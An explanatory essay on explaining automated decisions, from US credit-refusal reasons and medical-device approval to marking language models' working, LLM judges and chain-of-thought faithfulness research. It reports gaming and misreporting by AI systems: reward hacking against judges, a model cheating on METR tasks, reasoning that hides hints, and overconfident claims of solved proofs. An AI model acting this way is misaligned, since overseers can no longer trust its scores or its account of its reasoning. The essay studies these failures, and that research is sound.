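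An example from ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) shows how exact a reason has to be. A bank refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident with a strong credit score and a steady income because it could not determine whether the income would continue. The journal advised against giving "insufficient income" as the reason, since the current income was sufficient, and against giving "immigration status", since that was not the actual reason. It suggested telling the applicant that the bank could not determine whether the income would continue or stay stable.

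Scorecards need a rule for choosing which factors to name, and the commentary offers two methods. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. It then names the factors with the largest shortfalls. The two methods can give different answers. Suppose the pass mark is 100 and an applicant scores 80:

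| Factor | Applicant | Average for those who just passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 35 | 38 | 58 |
| Length of residence | 8 | 20 | 22 |
| Existing debt | 25 | 31 | 32 |
| Age of car | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| **Total** | **80** | **102** | **125** |

A lender that gives two reasons would name length of residence and existing debt under the first comparison, but payment record and length of residence under the second. Both notices would comply, although they might lead the applicant to fix different things. Both methods also assume that each factor adds its own points to the score, as in an additive model, whereas in a neural network the effect of one factor can depend on all the others. The CFPB acknowledged in a 2020 post, *Providing adverse action notices when using AI/ML models*, that these methods dated from 1982. It also listed the accuracy of explanation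 methods for complex models as a subject to explore.

### Which federal guidance still stands

ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported that, under a CFPB circular issued that year, lenders could not use complex algorithms if this left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) dealt with how lenders with complex models use the bureau's sample forms.

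The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*), in a batch of 67 documents. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the bureau cited in its notice a general policy of not issuing guidance and did not question any of the documents' conclusions. The statute, Regulation B and the official commentary remain in force. In a letter to Congress, the National Consumer Law Center (2026) maintains that lenders must still explain refusals made with AI. This seems right, because the circulars only interpreted an existing duty.

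*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a trade column, however, describes a new circular of 5 May 2026 that repeats the old position. This claim is doubtful because the law center's letter three months later cites only the two withdrawn circulars.

The bureau did change Regulation B in 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes, effective from 21 July, none of which concerns the duty to give reasons. One removed the "effects test", under which a lending policy could count as discriminatory because of its results, whatever the lender intended. Lenders must still disclose their reasons, but reasons alone are a weak substitute for a check on outcomes. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported a November 2026 warning from the Federal Reserve that rent and employment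 records can serve as proxies for unfair lending. A notice that accurately names "rental history" would not show the applicant whether that history had served as such a proxy.

The duty is also narrow. Federal law requires a landlord who rejects a tenant because of a credit report to name the agency that supplied it, but not to give reasons. Some states are going further. Under a Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, companies must provide more information within 30 days of an unfavourable automated decision, and people can have wrong data corrected and ask for a human review where this is commercially reasonable. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) adds that a federal court has temporarily restricted the law's enforcement.

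### Approval by tested performance

Regulators of medical devices mostly ask whether a device works rather than for the reasons behind its decisions. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading them. The maker had tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites, the setting where doctors would use it. Among the 819 patients with complete results, the program detected 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 89.5% of the others. The trial's targets, set in advance, were 85% and 82.5%.

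The FDA examines how makers design and check their software as well as what it outputs. But the maker did not have to give each patient the reasons for a result. This is close to what Alex John London recommends. Many other AI devices have had an easier route to market, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a new trial on patients.

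Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, a program that advises doctors can avoid regulation as a medical device if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption excludes programs that analyse medical images, so a program that reads scans cannot qualify by adding a heat map. MYCIN, which took typed facts and could print its rules, might have had a good case for exemption.

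Official European guidelines on data protection law, included in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022), also recommend testing algorithms to show that they perform as intended and do not produce discriminatory or unjustified results. Lenders and device makers could reasonably be required both to test their systems and to give reasons for decisions, since testing shows how often a system is wrong and a reason can help a person find out whether it was wrong about them.

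### Where a post-hoc explanation would be enough

None of these laws generally requires an interpretable model. A company may use a black box and explain it afterwards, but how accurate that explanation must be depends on which legal duty applies.

| Duty | What the organization must provide | Whether a post-hoc explanation could satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | How the system actually used the person's data to reach the result | Yes, if it is accurate and easy to understand |
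| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably, and a description of the procedure may cover much of it |
| US credit refusals | The specific principal reasons, from factors actually scored | Only if it names the factors that really led to the refusal |
| Medical device approval | Evidence that the device is safe and effective | No, although it may accompany that evidence |

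Counterfactuals fit the European rule well because a company can verify them by rerunning the model with the changed data. A local surrogate such as LIME is riskier under the American rule, because it may give a large weight to a factor that the model barely used. To test for this when the surrogate gives a large weight to length of residence, a lender can enter a longer residence and see whether the score improves.

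Changing one factor at a time can still miss the real reasons. Suppose a model refuses anyone who has either three late payments or debts above $20,000, and an applicant has both. Correcting either one alone doesn't change the decision, so neither appears to be a reason for it. The lender would have to change them together to discover that both were reasons. With 30 factors there are already 435 pairs to try, and an applicant cannot tell from the notice whether the lender tried any of them.

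## 2021 to 2026: marking a language model's answer or its working

A large language model given a sum usually writes out several steps before it answers, whereas a credit score is only a number, which the lender has to explain afterwards. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought. They can mark the answer, the working or both, as a teacher marks homework, but they can do so without knowing whether the written steps reflect the computation inside the model.

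Suppose Ana buys four pens at £3 each, pays with a £20 note and wants to know her change. A model writes:

1. 4 × £3 = £14
2. £20 − £14 = £8

Both steps are wrong, but the errors cancel out, so the answer of £8 is right. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (Shukla, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) calls this a silent reasoning failure, because a test that checks only answers cannot detect it.

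The marks matter even more when developers use them to train the model. Under outcome supervision, the reward depends only on the answer, so training makes the model more likely to write all of this text again, including the errors. If Ana pays with a £50 note next time, a model that repeats the first step will probably get the change wrong. Under process supervision, someone marks each step and would mark the first one wrong. Marking steps also helps when the answer is wrong, because it shows where the mistake is. But it takes more work, because a person usually has to read the steps, while a program can check the answer by comparing two numbers.

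### Similar accuracy, different working

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared marking a model's answers with marking its working in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They used GSM8K, a 2021 collection of school word problems with written solutions and whole-number answers.

For the outcome method, the researchers showed a language model five worked examples and had it write 96 solutions to each training problem. They kept the solutions with the right final answer, trained the model on those, and repeated the cycle. For the process method, they trained the same model to imitate the full solutions that people had written. In the test, each model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and gave its most common answer. People then checked every step behind 200 right answers from each model.

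Uesato and colleagues also trained judges, which are separate models that score solutions, and used them to choose among the 96.

| Training method | How the answer was chosen | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Full written solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Judge trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
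| Full written solutions | Judge trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Full written solutions | Judge trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The first two models gave almost the same number of right answers, but the one trained on answers alone used bad working for nearly twice as many of them. The people checking the steps often disagreed, so the rates of bad working among right answers are rough. If both checkers had to find an error, the rates were 7.9% for the model trained on answers alone and 4.8% for the other. If one checker was enough, they were 31.7% and 18.0%.

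In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model had to work out how many masks he uses in two days. It correctly calculated six masks a day and 12 in total. But it wrote in its explanation that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are "2 days in a day", so a child could not learn anything from it.

The judge trained only on answers was better than expected at checking steps. It agreed with people's marks for individual steps 85% of the time, but it agreed with the answer marks it had been trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step was easier for it than working out the answer. They warn that the result may not hold outside mathematics, because in mathematics bad steps rarely lead to a right answer. An assistant rewarded when users are satisfied, for example, might get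 more reward by manipulating them.

They advised rewarding outcomes where a reliable and complete measure exists, as it may for the power consumption and area of a computer chip, and marking the process elsewhere. Rewarding answers also took much less work, because it needed only a number for each problem rather than a whole written solution.

### 800,000 marked steps

The following year, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) paid people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions for *Let's Verify Step by Step*, whereas Uesato and colleagues had labels for only 1,560 solutions. The problems came from MATH, a collection of harder competition problems. Most of the labelled solutions were convincing but wrong, because the researchers picked ones that ended in a wrong answer but that their current judge had rated highly.

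The judge they trained on these labels estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates together:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Ten steps at 0.98 each multiply to a score of about 0.82. If one of the ten drops to 0.3, the score falls to about 0.25, so a single doubtful step can give a long solution a low score.

To test the judge, a version of GPT-4 wrote many solutions to each problem, the judge picked the one with the highest score, and a program checked its final answer. On 500 held-out MATH problems, 78.2% of the chosen solutions had the right answer. The researchers also tried exams published after they had collected the model's training data:

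| Exam | Most common answer | Judge trained on answers | Judge trained on steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus (45 questions) | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry (60) | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics (45) | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (84) | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| **All 234** | **61.3%** | **63.8%** | **72.9%** |

On the three AP exams, which American pupils take for university credit, the judge trained on answers did worse than choosing the most common answer.

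The comparison was not quite even, because the two judges had trained on different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which their best judge replaced the human markers and every new judge trained on the same solutions. Marking each step still worked best. Marking whole solutions right or wrong worked better when the best judge did it than when a program checked the final answer, probably because the judge could reject a solution whose errors had cancelled out to give the right answer. Part of the weakness of outcome supervision therefore comes from cases like Ana's change.

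The researchers concluded that marking the working improves performance, at least in mathematics. But they measured performance by final answers, so the experiment does not show how often the chosen solutions were sound throughout. They also used the judge only to choose among solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. A judge's weaknesses matter most when a model is trained to earn its approval.

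### Why DeepSeek went back to rewarding answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek avoided that risk by not using a judge for reasoning problems. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained R1-Zero on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. A program gave the model one reward for a correct result and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places, but it did not mark the reasoning.

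For each question the model wrote 16 solutions, and the training procedure compared each solution's reward r with those of the group:

advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so a solution with a right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and one with a wrong answer about −0.58. Training makes the right solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. It reinforces any bad steps in a right solution as much as the good ones.

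R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American math contest with whole-number answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek did not show it any human solutions during this training because it suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit the model.

DeepSeek avoided judges of both answers and steps because it had seen models exploit them. In this problem, called reward hacking, a model learns over many rounds of training to produce more of the kinds of text that a judge overrates. Retraining the judge to keep up is expensive. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had tried judges of steps early on and dropped them, partly because it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to tell whether that step is correct.

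*VeriGate* (2026) also warns that models trained directly on a step judge's scores can exploit the judge's flaws without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that checking answers with a program had removed this weakness, and that a learned judge of steps brings it back. It therefore has programs check the steps wherever they can. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rewarding a model for correctly predicting whether a solution's outcome is right also makes it better at checking steps, which avoids paying people to label them.

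R1-Zero's working was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made its working easier to follow but the model slightly less accurate.

### Experts mark the 2025 olympiad

AIME scores like R1-Zero's did not show whether the models could produce a sound argument. In March 2025 Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, a group from Sofia and Zurich, tested this in *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, which has six problems that require full proofs. They gave the leading models the problems within hours of the problems' publication, so the first models tested could not have seen the solutions, and they added newer models later. Each model tried every problem four times. Four former members or finalists of national olympiad teams marked each proof out of seven, with two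 markers for each problem.

The best of the 11 models averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven scored 5% or less. The original DeepSeek-R1 got 2.0. Most of the points came from the two easiest problems.

The olympiad is also harder than AIME, so a model that reasoned soundly at AIME level might still have failed it. But the markers found faults that seemed to come from answer-only training. Models checked a pattern for a few small numbers and asserted that it always held, which is a good way to guess a numerical answer but proves nothing. One model, QwQ, correctly worked out that all even numbers solved a problem, then gave its final answer as the single number 2. Petrov and colleagues blame the habit of putting one answer in a box for a program to read. The models also almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas people who fail an olympiad problem usually know it.

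Petrov and colleagues then asked models to do the marking, and gave them a correct solution and the marking scheme that the group had drawn up for its experts. One of them, OpenAI's o3-mini, gave these marks:

| Model that wrote the proofs | Experts' mark, out of 42 | o3-mini's mark |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 20.4 |
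| DeepSeek-R1, original version | 2.0 | 19.3 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 |

OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own proofs about 22 times the mark that experts gave them, and it gave its highest marks to one of the weakest models. The marks from o4-mini, another OpenAI model, were much closer to the experts' but were biased towards proofs by OpenAI's models. A developer who had used o3-mini's marks as rewards would have trained a model to write bad proofs.

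### Gold medals and a judge of judges

Scores had risen by July 2025, when Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had scored 35 out of 42 at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language. The olympiad's markers graded Google's proofs, and former medallists graded OpenAI's.

DeepSeek changed its approach too. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), it acknowledged that a right answer does not guarantee right reasoning and that theorem proving often has no final number to check, so it trained a judge. Experts scored proofs 1 if complete, 0.5 if sound with small gaps, and 0 if seriously wrong, and the judge learned to list a proof's faults and predict its score.

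This judge could be right for the wrong reasons, correctly failing a proof but pointing to a fault that was not there. DeepSeek trained a second judge to check whether the listed faults were real. DeepSeek then rewarded the model that wrote the proofs for good proofs and for honest assessments of its own work, which addresses the false confidence that Petrov and colleagues had found.

DeepSeek reported that the resulting model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 international olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for American and Canadian undergraduates. Solutions to both were public before DeepSeek released the model, so these scores are weaker evidence than marks for proofs written on the day of the contest.

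### What a proof checker certifies

For some proofs, a program can replace the judge. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A small core program accepts a proof only if every inference follows from the axioms, the definitions and theorems already proved. It would reject the step 4 × 3 = 14 whatever came next and however fluent the writing was. This kind of checking is less convenient than having a person read the steps. Petrov and colleagues note that one small slip can make the program reject an otherwise good proof.

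Lean checks that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but not that the statement means what its author says it means. For example, subtracting 5 from 3 in Lean's natural numbers gives 0, because none of them are negative, and someone who forgets this may prove a different theorem from the one they intended. The assumptions may also contradict one another, and Lean will then accept a proof of anything. This would happen if they implied that some number is both odd and even. An author can also add an unproved claim as an extra axiom, so a reader should check which axioms a proof uses.

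A person therefore still has to read the statement and its definitions, but these are usually much shorter than the proof.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with Lean proofs. OpenAI says the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers* (2026). Readers can concentrate on the statements of the formally proved results, but mathematicians will have to check the arguments for the others, which may take years.

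### Whether models notice flawed working

Lean can check only arguments written in its language, so developers often ask language models to judge reasoning. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested whether these models notice bad working that ends in a right answer. They took solved problems, mostly from GSM8K and MATH, and spoiled the solutions in four ways while keeping the final answer correct: removing a fact from the question, shuffling the steps, deleting an essential step, or replacing the argument with one that assumed its conclusion.

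Nine leading models from several companies solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. When they graded the spoiled solutions, OpenAI's o1 flagged only 25.2% of them as flawed, GPT-5 flagged 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5, the best, flagged 83.4%. The models did well when bad working led to a wrong answer.

In one problem, a collector has 60 vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the task is to find the number of trucks. The spoiled solution is full of invented jargon, and its only reason for the answer of 20 is that 20 fits. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, crediting it with an equation it did not contain and dismissing the jargon as a matter of style.

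Sun and colleagues also tested 195 people, who solved 80.8% of the problems and noticed 74.5% of the spoiled solutions. They conclude that people judge reasoning almost as well as they produce it, while models do not. But the people worked only on material from GSM8K, while the models also had harder problems. People did little better than chance when a step was missing, and teachers might disagree about how many marks to deduct for that.

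The researchers think the right answer influenced the models' verdicts. To test this on four open models, they took spoiled solutions that a model had passed and added one to the final answer without changing the working. The models reversed between 50% and 87% of their verdicts. Some of these reversals are reasonable, because a wrong answer is an extra fault that any marker should penalize. In other tests, however, the models often solved the problem themselves, noted that the answers matched, and then ignored or excused the bad step. Sun and colleagues suspect that answer-only training causes this, but they did not compare models trained in different ways. Judges trained to check steps had similar trouble.

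Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, gave four models the right answer before asking them to find the bad steps in a solution. This made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons, so knowing the answer probably does most harm when a model uses it instead of checking the steps.

Seeing the working can also lead a judge to accept a wrong answer. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) used factual questions that a small model, Qwen3-8B, answered correctly only 23.2% of the time. As a judge, the same model accepted 57.8% of the answers when it saw them alone and 88.0% when it also saw the reasoning. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw the reasoning, the share it accepted fell from 43.0% to 18.8% and its verdicts became more accurate. But even the study's strong judges accepted more wrong answers when a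 better model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had written the reasoning.

Developers cannot assume that a model will catch its own bad reasoning. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models write a correct answer with a deliberately wrong reason, then asked each model to assess its own response. GPT-4o always recognized that its reason was wrong, while GPT-5 did no better than chance. The test does not show whether GPT-5 missed the flaw or had failed to write a flawed reason.

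### When the score itself is wrong

DeepSeek's case for rewarding outcomes depends on being able to check them reliably. A sum is easy to check because it has one right answer. Developers usually check a long programming task with automatic tests, which a program can pass without doing what its users wanted.

In June 2026, METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol passed some tasks by cheating, meaning it got the score without properly doing the task. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, and over 270 hours if METR counted them as successes.

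The two figures differ by a factor of more than 20, partly because of how METR calculates them. It fits a curve to the success rates on tasks of different lengths and finds where the curve crosses 50%. For example, if a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 45% of 16-hour tasks, the curve crosses 50% at about 11 hours. If counting cheating as success raises those rates to 85% and 70%, the crossing moves to about 226 hours, far longer than any task in this hypothetical test. METR did not consider its June figures robust, and it had already said that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The lower figure is the better guide to what the model can do without cheating, but its accuracy also depends on finding all the cheating.

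Tests can also reject correct work. SWE-bench is a benchmark in which a model must fix a reported fault in real software, and the fix must pass automatic tests. In 2024 OpenAI had experienced programmers review 1,699 of the benchmark's problems. They found that the tests for 61% of these might reject a valid solution. OpenAI kept 500 problems that passed the review and released them as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability.

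In February 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, which The Decoder describes in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. It covered 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 82 of these (59.4%) still had tests that rejected correct solutions. For example, a test may require a particular function name that the fault report never mentions.

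OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A model that has memorized the original programmer's fix can pass a test that rejects a correct solution written from scratch. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a higher score near the top of the ranking may reflect more memorization rather than better programming. OpenAI stopped treating the benchmark as a useful measure of coding ability.

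## 2023 to 2026: whether a model's stated reasoning is its real reasoning

A language model writes its chain of thought the same way it writes everything else, one word or part of a word at a time. It produces each piece through a calculation involving billions of weights, which does not appear in the text. The chain of thought may therefore resemble MYCIN's record of the rules it had tried without showing what decided the answer.

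The written steps can still affect the answer, because the model uses everything it has written so far to produce the next word. If it writes "4 × £3 = £12", it can use the 12 in the next line. But it may also write steps towards an answer it has already settled on internally. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, warn that a chain of steps can be fluent and consistent yet have no causal connection with the answer. Reading the chain more carefully cannot reveal this, so researchers change something and observe the effect, as Oskar Pfungst did with the horse Clever Hans.

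### Prompts with a planted bias

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 sets of reasoning questions, using prompts that biased the models toward a particular answer. In one version, the prompt included a few solved multiple-choice questions as examples, with the options reordered so that the right answer was always (A). In another, the prompt suggested an answer. The bias lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points.

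The models' explanations argued for the biased answers on other grounds. The researchers read 426 of these explanations, and only one mentioned the bias. A reader would have seen an ordinary argument for (A), with no sign that the position of earlier answers had influenced it.

The experiment shows that a chain of thought can leave out something that changed the answer. It does not show how often this happens with ordinary questions, because Turpin and his colleagues designed the prompts to mislead the model.

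### Changing the chain and watching the answer

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used ordinary questions and changed the chain instead. They had an assistant with 175 billion weights write 100 chains for each question, about four sentences long on average. They then tried four changes:

- cutting the chain short and asking for the answer at once,
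- putting a mistake in one sentence and letting the model continue from there,
- replacing the whole chain with dots, and
- having a model reword the chain.

One question said that 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, and asked what share of the whole population has at least four. The model's original reasoning correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in that reasoning, the model's answer changed too. It continued from the altered text to 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

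This happened much more with some kinds of question than others. The table's last column shows how often cutting the chain short changed the answer, averaged over the places where the researchers cut it.

| Questions | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Different answer when cut short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 44% |
| Logic problems (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 26% |
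| Exams in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 12% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 59% | 63% | 11% |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 96% | 96% | 2% |

The model hardly needed a chain of thought for the easy science questions, because it got 96% right without one. The steps it wrote might still have correctly described how it reached its answers, but the test provides no evidence that they did. On the logic problems, the chain of thought often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy, so a model can depend on its written steps without becoming much more accurate.

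The dots did not raise accuracy, which suggests that the chain helps through its content and not just by giving the model more time to compute. Rewording the chain also made little difference, so the model was probably not storing useful information in its choice of words.

On seven of the eight sets of questions, a model with 13 billion weights changed its answer more often after writing out its reasoning than the model with 175 billion did. The larger model could probably answer more of the questions without writing anything. As models improve, their written reasoning may therefore become a worse guide to how they answer the same question, although harder questions can make them depend on it again.

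Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no separate way to observe the model's real computation and compare it with the chain of thought. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) extends their test by corrupting steps at different positions and examining the network's internal activity as well as its answers.

### Hints that the chain leaves out

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, applied Turpin's idea to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains before answering. They asked each question twice, once with a hint pointing to a particular answer. When the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain mentioned the hint:

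rate = switches where the chain mentions the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its stated reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). The reasoning tended to be longer when it left out the hint, so the models were not simply being brief. Further training on right answers raised the rates only modestly before the gains stopped. When training rewarded models for exploiting a hint, they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

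Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and more explicit hints. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the chains of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, though the rate depended heavily on the hint.

| What the hint claimed | Share of chains that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
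| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| A label attached to the question gave this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had taken this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The models' rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size made little difference. Two models with 32 billion weights scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

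DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the 2025 figure, but this does not show that chains of thought had become more faithful. Young gives three likely reasons for the difference: blunter hints, possible changes to the model, and a judge using a broader definition of acknowledging a hint.

The results depend heavily on the choice of judge. The main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the chain depended on the hint. A second method first searched for telltale words and sent only unclear cases to three other models. It put DeepSeek-R1 at 94.8% and raised Qwen3.5-27B from 68.3% to 98.9%, moving that model from seventh place to first. Some of the gap may come from chains in which a model mentions the professor and then argues as if the professor had no influence, and a single percentage cannot show whether such a chain is faithful.

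People who see only the model's final reply learn even less. In a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the information. That is a strong reading, since a short reply leaves out most of a long chain. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models went further and denied seeing any hint, even though their answers followed it.

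### Whether an omission makes a chain unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests count an incomplete account as a false one. A network's answer depends on too many influences for a paragraph to list. Suppose a hint points to B, and the model writes a sound argument for B and answers B because of that argument. The chain of thought omits the hint but still reports part of what led to the answer.

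They tested three small models with hints like Young's, and the usual test labelled at least 80% of the chains unfaithful. They then applied other tests to the same chains. In many experiments, replacing a chain with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, with rates as high as 60%. In another test, they trained a model to forget one written step and checked whether its answer changed. For one model, at least half of the chains they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. Tests of faithfulness can therefore give conflicting results for the same chain.

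The researchers also had the models write many chains for each question and measured the probability that at least one would mention the hint. With the professor's hint, that probability rose to nearly 90% for one model after 16 chains but stayed below 50% for the other two. The researchers take the rise as a sign that the chains were incomplete rather than unfaithful.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. If each chain has probability p of mentioning the hint, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of k chains mentions it is

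1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each chain has only a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentions it is about 81%. The result shows that the model can produce a chain that mentions the hint, but a person usually reads only one chain, and at that rate nine out of ten would not mention it. For the other two kinds of hint, generating more chains made little difference.

The objection does show that omitting a hint doesn't make everything in a chain false. How much the omission matters depends on the reader's purpose. A reader can check a proof without knowing what prompted it, but to understand why a model refused a loan, they need to know which factor was decisive.

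### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers can also try to read the computation directly, which supplies some of the independent evidence that Lanham and colleagues lacked. This is difficult because a single unit in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues therefore train a replacement model that imitates parts of the original using "features", units that often correspond to one recognizable concept. They can then diagram how features affect one another in producing an answer.

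Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. When the model added 36 and 59, the diagram showed two calculations running side by side:

1. One estimated the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92.
2. The other worked out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

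Together the two calculations gave 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. When the researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the diagram for the model's answer in this conversation showed the same two calculations as before.

The researchers identified what each feature did by running the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and seeing when the feature was active. Since a diagram of the replacement model might not match the original, they also changed features inside Claude itself. The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in other kinds of text, including a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced that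 feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the year the model predicted changed from 1995 to 1998, which is good evidence that the feature supplies the last digit.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to add and learning to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text. The resulting explanation is plausible but false, like the antlers in the deer example.

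In the addition example, the model had to answer in one word, so it explained its method afterwards and could not have used that explanation to find the sum. The example therefore does not show that every chain of thought is false. If the model had written out the carrying first, those steps might have helped produce the answer. But the researchers also found a misleading chain of thought written before an answer. The prompt supplied a target answer, and the model worked backwards from it to make up an intermediate value that would lead to the target.

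The method gave the researchers a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Even in those examples, the diagrams captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method also took as given the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words. A hospital or a bank therefore could not use it to certify the reasons behind every answer.

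### Words that a model is ready to write

In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers described another method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It looks for internal activity that makes the model more likely to write a particular word, now or later. Its central calculation is

J = average of ∂(activity in the final layer) / ∂(activity in an earlier layer)

The fraction measures how a small change in the earlier layer would alter the final one, from which the model picks its next word. The researchers average it over a thousand prompts, so that it reflects the model's general tendencies rather than one text, and call the result the Jacobian lens. Applying the lens to the activity at any point gives a ranked list of words.

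In one test, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while working out 3² − 2. The model wrote only the sentence, but it also did the calculation. In the middle of "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven".

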